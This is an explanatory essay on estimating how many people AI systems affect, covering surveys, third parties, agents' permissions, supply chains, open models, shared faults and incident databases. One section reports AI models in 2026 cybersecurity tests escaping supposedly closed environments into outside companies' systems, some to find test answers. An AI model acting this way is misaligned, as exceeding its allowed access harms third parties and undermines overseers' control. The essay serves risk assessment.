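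Age is one of the less sensitive traits a company could infer about its users. A company that inferred which users were disabled, bereaved or in debt would create a list that blackmailers and predatory lenders could exploit. People who ask about a symptom haven't agreed to be listed as sick. A leak would harm the people the company wanted to protect, and would harm them more if the list were accurate.

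However, a company doesn't need a list to count people, because it can check a random sample. If a twelfth of 1.2 billion users are minors, checking 10,000 users would give an estimate of about 100 million minors, with a margin of error of about 6.5 million. But participation would have to be voluntary, and children who lied about their age are unlikely to volunteer.

Companies can also use randomised response, which produces answers that are useful only in total. Each person secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so a single "yes" doesn't reveal that person's true answer. If 55% of people say "yes", about 50 points come from the coin and the other five come from the half who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 10%. With 1,000 people, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 2 points for a direct question. That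 might be acceptable for debt, which is common, but would be useless for a rare condition.

Outside surveys keep the information away from the company. Pew asked for a parent's permission, and an independent ethics board reviewed the study. But requiring permission excludes some teens, possibly including those who get on badly with their parents and confide in a chatbot instead.

The privacy objection is therefore strongest when a company labels individuals only to count them. But a company has to decide which accounts belong to children before it can give them a safer version. Once OpenAI has predicted which users are children, publishing the total for a large country reveals almost nothing more about anyone. A chatbot company may have no good reason to label each user for grief, debt or disability. For these groups, a sample or an outside survey would give a less precise number but intrude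 much less on privacy.

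## People affected by a system they do not use

Surveys and age checks count only people who use a system, so they leave out third parties, such as a job applicant whose CV is processed by an employer's software. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) argues that most risk assessments focus on the companies that build and deploy AI and overlook the people it affects.

The way to count third parties depends on how the system reaches them:

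| Third parties | Example | What to multiply |
|---|---|---|
| People the system decides about | Job applicants, patients, benefit claimants | Decisions per year × people per decision |
| People near it | Pedestrians around a driverless car | Distance travelled × people passed per km |
| People its output depicts or names | Someone shown in a fake photo | Outputs per year × share about real people × people per output |
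| People a user targets | Recipients of scam messages | Users who try × targets per user |
| People an AI agent can reach | Customers whose data is on a computer it enters | Computers within reach × people who depend on each |

These products give the number of contacts, so a person who applies for ten jobs is counted ten times. Dividing by the average number of contacts per person gives the number of distinct people.

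### People a system decides about

Suppose 200 employers use the same tool to screen job applications, and each receives 1,500 applications a year. The tool makes 300,000 decisions a year. If the average applicant applies to four of the employers, those decisions concern 75,000 people. If each employer has five recruiters who use the tool, it has 1,000 users.

The average of four applications per person is hard to estimate. Each employer sees only its own applicants, and the software company may not be allowed to match them across employers. The company could survey applicants drawn from a sample of applications, but someone who sends ten applications is ten times as likely to be drawn as someone who sends one.

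Suppose 50,000 people send one application each and 25,000 send ten. The true average is four applications per person, but the average in a sample of applications would be 8.5. Dividing 300,000 by 8.5 gives about 35,000 people, less than half the real number. To correct this, the company can count each sampled application as one person if the applicant applied once, and as a tenth of a person if they applied ten times. These values average 0.25, and 300,000 × 0.25 gives the correct 75,000.

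The overlap also affects who bears the errors. If the tool wrongly rejects 2% of applications, it makes 6,000 mistakes a year. They could be unrelated, or the tool could misread the same CV in the same way at every employer:

| | Unrelated errors | Same error at every employer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | about 5,600 | 1,500 |
| People wrongly rejected by ten employers | almost none | 500 |

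The 500 people in the last row would be rejected from every job they applied for through the tool. No single employer would notice, because each would see the same 2% error rate in both cases.

Some decisions affect more than one person. Vei and colleagues mention the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk-prediction system wrongly identified thousands of families as fraudsters. If an office uses such a system to assess 10,000 families a year, and the families have 3.5 members on average, 35,000 people are exposed.

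### What the EU's rights assessment asks for

Deployers covered by Article 27 of the EU's AI Act have to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment has to cover how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system, the categories of people affected, the risks to them, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The deployer then reports the results to the national regulator.

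This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt, even though the Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. If the 200 employers in the example were ordinary private companies, none of them would have to do the assessment.

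The Act doesn't require a head count, so "applicants for housing benefit" is an acceptable category whether there are 500 of them or 500,000. The statement about frequency can help only if it is specific. If a deployer reports 400 decisions a day on 250 days a year, the regulator can calculate a total of 100,000 decisions a year. It can calculate almost nothing from a report of "daily use".

Leaving out the number of people affected is defensible in an assessment of rights, because a wrongful refusal matters to the person refused even if it happens to nobody else. But without it, a regulator that receives 1,000 assessments would find it hard to decide which to check first. The Act requires the EU's AI Office to write a template questionnaire, which could ask for the yearly number of decisions and the number of distinct people affected.

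### Bystanders, people in the output and targets

A delivery robot that travels 20 km a day and passes 40 people per kilometre has 800 encounters a day, or 292,000 a year. If it always works in the same district of 15,000 residents, most are repeat encounters. The number of encounters is the better measure of exposure to collisions, while the number of distinct people is the better measure of exposure to a camera that stores faces.

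Almost anyone could be the subject of generated images or text, so the number of people who could be depicted is too large to be informative. The number actually depicted is a better measure, but it can't be inferred from the number of images, because ten thousand fake images could all show one famous singer or each show a different schoolchild. Text is also hard to count from because people share names. If a chatbot invents a criminal conviction for someone with a common name, everyone with that name in the same town may have to explain it.

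The number of people targeted by misuse depends mostly on a few users. Suppose 1,000 people misuse a chatbot: 990 harass one person each, and ten run scams that reach 100,000 people each. The ten scammers account for 99.9% of the roughly one million targets. The company may know how many accounts it has banned, but that count is a poor guide to the number of targets because it would be nearly the same without the scammers.

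### Why agents are the hardest case

Which people an AI agent can affect depends on its permissions and network access. An agent that can only book meeting rooms might affect the 300 people in one office. If it can also send email from an employee's account, it might reach that person's 800 contacts. If it can write to any address or use any website, there is no complete list of the people it could reach. An administrator could grant all this access in an afternoon, without changing the model or adding a user.

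Khlaaf argued in 2023 that the risks of a general-purpose model can't be assessed without a description of the conditions it is meant to operate in. An agent's permissions are a large part of that description. She also pointed out that in safety engineering, a system can be unsafe while doing exactly what its owner intended. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) gives the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel.

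A deployer can go through the system's permissions one at a time and count the people each one could affect. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) provides a suitable list of twelve classes of action, graded by how hard they are to undo. Drafting a document for a person is fully reversible, contacting someone outside is hard to reverse, and moving money is irreversible. If a bank's agent can write to 50,000 customers and release payments for 2,000 of them, the bank has two separate counts, and the smaller one is for the more serious action.

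Using an agent's permissions to estimate how many people it could affect works less well if the agent can create other agents or give them its credentials, which the paper calls "amplifying". Several agents together may also be able to do things that none could do alone, so adding up their individual permissions can miss some of the people affected.

Estimates also need to separate reversibility from reach. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), which proposes a severity scale for agents' actions, separates whether an action can be undone from whether it goes beyond the user's own files and accounts. Deleting the user's only copy of a photo is irreversible but affects no third party. Changing a shared calendar could make forty colleagues miss a meeting, even though the change is easy to reverse.

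### What agents do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best public measurement of how often AI agents' actions can be reversed. It analysed 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) made by agents that businesses had built on Claude. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

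That is reassuring about a typical action, but 0.8% of the sample is still about 8,000 actions. The share also looks different for a whole task. If a task takes 50 actions and each has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible action is:

1 − 0.992^50 ≈ 33%

Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower this figure. Anthropic couldn't check this because it couldn't reliably group its business customers' calls into tasks. It also used Claude to classify the actions and couldn't always tell real ones from simulations. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the 0.8% may be too low for agents in customer service or finance.

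The figure doesn't show how many people the actions reached, either. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, but emailing a list of 50,000 customers might also be a single tool call.

Agents seem to be getting more tools that can change things. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked more than 177,000 public tools for agents, using downloads as a proxy for use. According to a summary from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, the share of use involving "action" tools rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Action tools include those that send emails and steer drones, but also those that edit files, which often affects only the user, so the increase doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 0.8%.

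Deployers could get a better count from their own logs by recording how many outside people each action reaches. They can't rely on complaints. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described a record of what the agent had done, but only one clearly described a way to challenge an action. Deployers may have unpublished procedures for this, but an outsider whose booking has disappeared would have trouble finding them.

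### The test environments that weren't closed

In 2026, several AI companies discovered that their models had entered outside organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The companies had switched off some usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and thought the test environments were closed.

The largest known case involved Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test answers. The models had also used four accounts on four other services. They used two of those accounts only to read data.

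Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that in six of them, Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The published figures for these cases use several different units:

| Models | Whose systems they entered | Other published figures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype | Hugging Face, plus four accounts elsewhere | Five customer datasets at Hugging Face |
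| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company | A database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company | 15 outside systems ran harmful software that the model had published |
| An internal Anthropic model | One company | About 9,000 targets scanned |

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic had missed it because its original search left out some runs with internet access. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from other kinds of tests, and found no further cases as serious as these four.

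CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also entered another company's systems during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

None of the figures in the table is a number of people. Several hundred database rows could describe several hundred customers, or far fewer if each customer has a row for every purchase. The model could reach all 9,000 scanned targets, but it is known to have broken into only one company's application, so counting all 9,000 as victims would confuse exposure with harm.

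Counting only the five datasets also understates what happened at Hugging Face. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that they are only the customer content Hugging Face identified. The agents also reached an internal database, credentials and some of the company's source code. Hugging Face's first announcement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), advised users in general to replace their access tokens as a precaution, so the incident created work for many people whose data the agents may never have touched.

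Even the number of organisations is uncertain. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the agents also used a system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. OpenAI didn't name the four other services, so its count may already include this customer. Victims' own reports wouldn't have settled this, because the two organisations Anthropic first reached hadn't noticed the intrusions.

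### What an estimate would have said beforehand

An estimate made before these tests would probably have put the number of exposed outsiders at zero. OpenAI described its test environment as "highly isolated", with network access only for installing software packages. Anthropic's models were supposed to attack fictional companies and were told in their instructions that they had no internet access. Anthropic acknowledged that a test can look low-risk because its targets are all fictional.

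An estimate of zero outsiders exposed would have been wrong for different reasons at the two companies. At Anthropic, a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so outsiders were exposed from the start. Checking the connection before the tests could have revealed this. OpenAI had a barrier, but the models found a previously unknown weakness in it. No simple check would have revealed that weakness, so the estimate should have included a chance that the barrier would fail. Drone operators likewise have to examine the area around controlled ground in case the drone escapes.

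An estimate for a closed environment therefore needs three factors:

expected outsiders reached = test runs × chance that a run gets out × people reached each time

In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs got out, or about one in 23,500, which gives a rough value for the second factor. At that rate, a company with 100,000 runs a year would expect about four to get out. The rate could be very different elsewhere. According to Scientific American, the AI Security Institute tested seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in twelve. Some of the actions were directed at what the institute, quoted by Willison, called "real people and organisations", but those attempts failed and the institute knew of no harm.

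The institute's rate is almost 2,000 times Anthropic's, but the institute counted any action outside the test's limits, whether or not it succeeded, while Anthropic counted only actual break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had also given the model internet access on purpose, so an estimate of the people exposed in that test could not have started from zero.

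Whether a model stays inside its test environment also depends on the task. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside its limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. These rates don't apply to ordinary tests, most of which can be solved inside the environment. But they are a good reason not to assume that a model will stay inside when it can't complete its task there and has a way out.

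The number of people affected by each escape is the hardest factor to estimate. Suppose 99 escapes out of 100 expose the records of 300 people, and one exposes a platform with 10 million users. The average is about 100,000 people per escape, almost entirely because of the one rare case. If that case were ten times rarer, the average would fall to about 10,000, and a company with four escapes a year could not tell which figure was right.

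Some of the outsiders could have been identified in advance. In the Opus 4.7 case, a search would have shown that the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. OpenAI's models went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test, and the test's designers could have made the same inference. A company can list such likely targets, count the people who depend on them, and give a separate worst-case estimate for everyone else on the internet.

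## Systems built on a model and the people who rely on them

Some people use an AI model without knowing it, through a product whose maker buys the model from another company. A patient who types a question into a clinic's website may get an answer from a model whose developer has never heard of the clinic. Counting these people requires tracing the chain of companies between the developer and the user, and each company sees only part of that chain.

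Suppose a developer sells access to its model to a software firm, which builds a booking assistant and sells it to 300 clinics:

| Link | Who can count it | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to software firm | The developer, from its bills | What the product does and how many people use it |
| Software firm to clinics | The software firm, from its contracts | How many patients each clinic has |
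| Clinic to patients | The clinic | Which version of which model writes the answers |
| Patient to relatives who hear the advice | Nobody | |

If a cloud company resells the model, the developer may not know who its own customers are either. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) lists a case in which ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gets access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service.

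Developers can count the accounts that use their API, but one account can belong to an app with many users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, warns that the count therefore underestimates reach "to a degree that is difficult to quantify". Surveys don't solve this problem, because people often don't know which model an app runs on.

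### Estimating reach along the chain

A provider could still make a rough estimate:

people reached = customers × users per customer × share who use a function that calls the model − overlap

The share of users who rely on the model depends on which functions it powers, not just how many. If it powers one of a banking app's ten functions, nearly every user may rely on it if that function is the search box, but perhaps only 2% if it is a mortgage calculator, so an estimate of 10% could be far off in either direction. The overlap is the people who use several of the products, whom the multiplication counts more than once.

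Here is the calculation for an invented provider. The last column is the high estimate divided by the low one after each step.

| | Low | Middle | High | High ÷ low so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 4,500 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 1.2 |
| Users per customer | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 4.9 |
| Share who use a function that calls the model | 15% | 30% | 60% | 20 |
| Share left after removing overlap | 60% | 80% | 90% | 29 |
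| **People reached** | **2 million** | **12 million** | **59 million** | **29** |

The provider knows its number of customers almost exactly, yet the final range runs from 2 million to 59 million people. That range assumes that every estimate is wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some of them cancel out. The four estimates could each be off by a factor of about 1.1, 2, 2 and 1.2, which combine as follows:

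combined factor = e^√(ln²1.1 + ln²2 + ln²2 + ln²1.2) ≈ 2.7

This gives a range of about 4 to 32 million, which is roughly as imprecise as the ground risk classes for drones.

The real range could be wider, because a few customers may have most of the users. Suppose 4,999 customers have 10,000 users each and one has 100 million. The true average is about 30,000, but a survey of 100 random customers has only a 2% chance of including the largest one, and without it the survey's average will be 10,000. A provider can avoid this by asking each of its largest customers how many users it has and sampling only the rest.

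### What supply-chain maps show

Outsiders have tried to use public documents to trace the chain of organisations connected to model developers. Cen and colleagues searched month by month for news about 36 developers and used a language model to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 documents. Their map covers about 9,700 organisations from November 2022 to October 2026.

In a filtered version of the map with 4,520 organisations, Google supplies 1,019 of them directly or through one intermediary, Anthropic 924 and OpenAI 852. These figures cover other supplies as well as models, such as cloud computing. With Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia included, the figures add up to 4,764, which is more than the number of organisations on the filtered map, so some must depend on more than one of the five.

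The links on the map are mostly accurate, but it leaves others out. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships against the original documents. They confirmed 45 in full, found one error and couldn't check the other four. Private contracts never appear on the map, and about 80% of the relationships recorded in a given month are each found in only one document, so a slightly different search would probably have missed many of them. The map also counts a hospital chain and a two-person start-up as one organisation each.

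Product makers often don't say which model they use. Ma, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications*, examined 3,859 apps on Hugging Face and found that only 2,008 named their models. They collected 2,975 models that these apps use directly, then followed fine-tuning links (where one developer trains another's model further) to 106,236 related models. Following links from model to model favours large families of related models. Still, about 43% of the models in the study rely on other models and could inherit their flaws.

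Separate model families can also share ancestors. *Model Maps* (2026) traces models back to the datasets, benchmarks and other models that went into them, and records 1,357 dependencies among 681 items. A flaw in a popular dataset could therefore turn up in the models of rival companies.

### Open-weight models

The formula for reach doesn't work for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model for anyone to run. These developers have no complete customer list and receive no usage data from people who run their own copies, but they and everyone else can see the number of downloads.

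*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. A download here means any request for a model's files, including those from automated tests. As with Google's Gemma models, the total can't be turned into a number of people.

Stricter counting removes some of the noise. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre, Akiki and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day. For many of their comparisons, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps downloading old models that hardly anyone uses. Even a perfect count would show only how many people downloaded a model, not what they did with it.

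Downloads also rank models differently from actual use. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for nearly half of the 2.04 billion downloads, but on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, DeepSeek led the open models in January 2026 with 31% of the tokens. Longpre and colleagues consider OpenRouter's users too unusual to represent the market, while Lambert and Brand find that the measures agree on the main trends. Downloads are probably good enough to show that use is growing, but not to count the people exposed.

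A more direct method is to look for the computers that run the models. *Silent Brothers*, a security study by SentinelLABS, scanned the internet for 293 days and found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models in 130 countries. Most of the activity came from 23,000 of them, and nearly half of all the machines let the model use tools, such as to run code. The scan missed machines behind company firewalls, which may well include most commercial deployments, and couldn't show how many people used each machine.

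Many users also run modified copies of a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, describes one IBM model with 146 derivatives. A safety test of IBM's original may not apply to any of them. Longpre and colleagues found that a community account that repackages other developers' models accounted for 16% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025, compared with 10% for DeepSeek's own account.

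Exposure to a flaw can last much longer with open models. A company can replace a model it hosts for every customer in an afternoon, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

### What companies disclose about downstream use

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 points of information that a company could publish. The average score was 41. Averages were lower for usage data (25%) and for impact (29%), which covers who uses the model and in which products. OpenAI scored 20% on usage data and 14% on impact, Google 0% and 29%, and Anthropic 60% and 29%. None of the 13 published detailed figures on how much people use its main model.

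A company can score high without knowing how many people it reaches. IBM came first with 95 points and Writer came second, but both said they lack key information from deployers about how much people use their models and for what purposes. Under the scoring rules, a company can earn a point by admitting such a gap and naming who has the information. This is fair to companies that can't make their customers report, but it means a company could get a perfect score while the number of exposed people remains unknown.

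The questions also leave out most of the people in the chain. A developer is asked for the number of monthly users of its own five largest products, but only for the names of the five largest outside products. No question covers third parties, so the patients in the booking example would not appear in any answer, however open the developer was.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a review of 13 organisations by a non-profit coalition, finds that the public has more information about AI use than ever but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. It adds that companies that host their own models can study use without compromising privacy, so privacy is a weak excuse for not doing so. Reporting on open models is harder in practice.

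### The EU's reach criterion

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Annex XIII lists the criteria the Commission must consider when deciding whether a model belongs in this category. One criterion is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Commission presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission also considers the number of registered end users, but the annex sets no threshold for that number.

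The number of business users is a poor measure of how many people are exposed to a model's failures. Suppose 10,000 freelance translators, each working alone, have access to one model. Another model has only 40 business users, but they are banks with 5 million customers each, all of whom use their bank's chat assistant, which is built on the model. The banks' model exposes up to 200 million people but misses the business-user threshold that the translators' model meets with 10,000. Some of the translators may also have access without ever having used the model.

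Röttger and colleagues propose counting the people who interact directly with a model each month. Every company that offers general-purpose models to more than a set number of users, through an app or an API, would report how many users each model has to the regulator, which would add up the figures. The total would include the banks' customers and people who use an open model through a hosting company. The researchers suggest that reach should matter only when a model has millions of users.

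They expect double counting to be negligible, which may be optimistic, because someone who uses a chatbot at home and an assistant based on the same model at work would count twice. Their definition also leaves out people who never type anything into the system, such as a loan applicant whom the model assesses. They exclude these people because otherwise every internet user might count as within reach of the major models. The exclusion is sensible for a legal threshold, but a risk assessment has to include people like the loan applicant.

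### When everyone shares the same fault

A head count also doesn't show whether failures would reach people one at a time or all at once. Suppose a million people rely on a model, and each has a one in a million chance of harm per day. If the failures are independent, the model harms about one person a day. If the only possible failure is one that hits everyone at once, the model harms all million people on one day in a million, and nobody on the other days.

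| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number harmed per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days on which nobody is harmed | 37% | 99.9999% |
| Likely worst day in ten years | 6 people | nobody |
| Cases to learn from after ten years | about 3,650 | almost certainly none |
| Worst possible day | rarely more than 6 people | 1 million people |

The two models have the same average but different risks. The model with the shared fault has a 99.6% chance of going ten years without a failure, so it would look much safer than the other one.

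The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was a common-cause failure in which a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed its customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated the next day that the update had hit 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. These included machines at airlines, banks and hospitals, so the number of people affected had to be estimated separately. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights, which at 150 passengers per flight would be about a million people.

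With an AI model, even the machines would be hard to count. A developer would see errors in requests to its own servers, but not which clinics or banks had sent those requests through a reseller. It would see nothing from open-weight copies that others run themselves.

Companies can reduce the number of people exposed to a fault at once without making faults rarer. If a developer first sends an update to 1% of its million users and notices a fault before sending it to the rest, 10,000 people are exposed instead of a million. After its outage, CrowdStrike promised to release the kind of update that caused it in stages.

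Buying models from several developers offers less protection than it seems to, because the software around the models may be the same. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) describes an incident involving LiteLLM, a package that connects applications to many companies' models. A compromised component spread through several layers of AI software because those layers relied on the same build tools.

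### Many decision-makers with one model

Sharing a model can cause harm even when the model is running normally, as with the recruitment tool that misread the same CVs at every employer. Researchers call this reliance algorithmic monoculture. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), it is increasingly common in hiring, healthcare, lending and criminal justice, partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems.

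Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied a mathematical model in which several decision-makers choose among the same candidates using imperfect estimates of their quality. They proved that switching to one shared algorithm can make the decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one decision-maker's judgement. When employers judge candidates separately, one may hire a good candidate whom another has undervalued, but this can't happen if they all use a ranking that undervalues that candidate.

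Suppose good applicants each apply to three employers. If the employers use human recruiters, each recruiter wrongly rejects 20% of these applicants, independently of the others. If the employers share a tool, it wrongly rejects 10%, but they are the same people at all three employers.

| | Separate recruiters | Shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections per 100 good applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Good applicants whom all three reject | 0.8% | 10% |

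The tool makes half as many mistakes but shuts out more than twelve times as many people completely.

*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether models with shared components fail the same people. The researchers divided the rate at which every model failed a person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. For the shared tool above, this ratio would be 10% to 0.1%, or 100. In their experiments, sharing training data consistently raised the ratio. Sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt for particular tasks) had mixed effects, depending on the method of adaptation. Two products built on the same model therefore don't necessarily fail the same people.

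*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture makes it more likely that the same people lose out everywhere. The example above supports that worry only because it assumes that recruiters make independent mistakes. If half of their wrong rejections come from a prejudice that all three share, together they shut out about 10% of good applicants, roughly the same share as the tool. An employer could find out which case is closer to the truth by having several recruiters and the tool assess the same set of old applications.

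## What incident databases say about the number of people affected

Incident databases count failures that have already happened, but one failure can involve any number of people, so the count is a weak check on an exposure estimate. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples that each count as one incident. In 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. In 2020, researchers reported that five companies' speech recognition systems made almost twice as many errors for Black speakers as for white ones, which could affect millions of people. In 2024, Google's Gemini told one student to die.

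### The four main databases

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database (AIID). Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and editors decide whether to include it. They accept alleged harms and near misses, so some entries have no victims.

The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The monitor takes clusters of related articles from a news platform and uses language models to sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD uses "hazard" to mean an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which differs from the word's meaning in a risk assessment.

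AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes public submissions, and it includes controversies, such as disputes over the images a company used to train a model. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to reclassify the AIID's entries instead of collecting its own, so adding its total to the AIID's would count every incident twice.

| | What counts as an incident | Size | Information about people |
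|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | An alleged harm or near miss involving AI | About 1,600 | Names of the people or groups harmed |
| OECD AIM | An event in which AI directly or indirectly led to harm | 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards | Types of harm |
| AIAAIC | A sudden event that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | 905 in May 2024 | Types of harm and of people affected |
| MIT tracker | Same as the AIID | About 1,600 | Number of people, assigned by a language model |

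The OECD totals come from Mengesha and colleagues, the tracker totals from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and the AIAAIC totals from Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. AIAAIC has grown since then. Allmendinger and colleagues merged it with the AIID in September 2026 and found 2,872 distinct incidents since 2016, so AIAAIC must hold more than 1,200 that the AIID lacks.

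Apart from the MIT tracker, these databases describe who was affected but not how many people. Agarwal and Nene give "Facebook users" and "patients" as examples of harmed parties in the AI Incident Database (AIID). A tag like "Facebook users" could refer to one person or to billions. An older set of AIID severity labels distinguishes between "a small number" and "many" people killed or gravely injured, but gives no figures. Vei and colleagues used a version of AIAAIC in which experts had recorded the kinds of people each incident affected, but not how many.

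### The labels for 1,000 and 1 million people

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* charts medium- and high-severity incidents that harmed or exposed more than 1,000 or more than 1 million people. According to the accompanying text, high-severity incidents that exposed more than a million people "increased dramatically in 2024". *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) used a June 2026 copy of the underlying data, with 1,498 incidents, and reports that it has separate fields for the number of people.

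In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) describes the tool he built for the tracker. A Claude model reads all the reports about an incident, summarises them, identifies the harms and assigns risk categories. In a separate step, the model rates the severity of each harm without seeing the original reports, because commentary in them had led to mistakes. The tool also stores a short reason for every decision so that people can check the decisions.

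Mylius's explanation includes no rule for counting the people an incident harmed or exposed. Presumably the model takes a number from the news reports or infers one, and the chart then shows the incidents above each threshold.

The number of people exposed is especially uncertain without a rule for who counts as exposed. In the Gemini incident, one student received the message, but about 90 million people used the app at around that time. The incident exposed one person if the model counts only people who received a harmful reply, and about 90 million if it counts everyone who could have received one. By the second count, almost any fault in a popular chatbot passes the 1 million mark, so growth in use alone could explain part of the increase in 2024.

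Tests of the tracker have mostly examined labels other than the number of people affected. In spot checks, Mylius found that severity ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points on a five-point scale. Disagreements were less common for harms that can be measured in numbers, which is mildly encouraging for counts of people affected, at least when the news reports give a figure.

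In a pilot for MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers classified ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' final joint ratings at least that well, but 0.31 is a low standard. The pilot tested five kinds of label, not including the number of people affected.

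Testing the people labels would take fairly little work. Two readers could sort 200 incidents into four groups (under 1,000 people, 1,000 to 1 million, over 1 million, and "not stated"), once by people harmed and once by people exposed. Without the "not stated" option, a model may give a number that the incident report doesn't support. Until someone does this test, the labels are useful for finding large incidents to read about, but not for adding up victims.

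### From 2 cases to 110,025

Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for incidents in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm among American users, or failed to discourage it. A language model picked out the matching entries and estimated how many cases each one described. The researchers also searched the OECD monitor, where they removed duplicates and general articles by hand:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
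|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Cases those entries describe | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 |
| People harmed, after removing duplicates and general articles | 1 | 4 |

Entries in the AIID rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, while the number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold. Both 2024 entries were about individual suicides. Of the 2025 entries, six were about individuals, three reported safety tests in which chatbots gave dangerous replies, and three summarised a wider problem. Two of those summaries accounted for nearly all of the increase in cases. One was about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

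OpenAI's statement was about people at raised risk, not people harmed. Based on the totals, the other ten entries together appear to account for only 14 to 25 cases. Those cases may not all be people, because the study counted conversations and some of the conversations were tests.

The OECD monitor has the opposite problem, because its 77 entries for 2025 covered only three events, which harmed four people. Assuming one victim per entry would have overestimated the number of identified victims almost twentyfold. In the AIID, the same assumption would give 12 victims, which is too many if you count only the individual cases and far too few if you accept the summaries.

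Researchers can avoid most of this confusion by reporting individual cases, safety tests and summaries separately. Individual cases give a minimum number of victims. Tests show that a failure is possible, but nobody in them needed help. A summary can point to a useful source, such as a company's statement about its users. Researchers should read that source directly instead of relying on a model's guess about what it implies.

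### Which harms go missing

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that a harm has to pass before it appears in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The report then has to be picked up for the database and judged to fit the definition.

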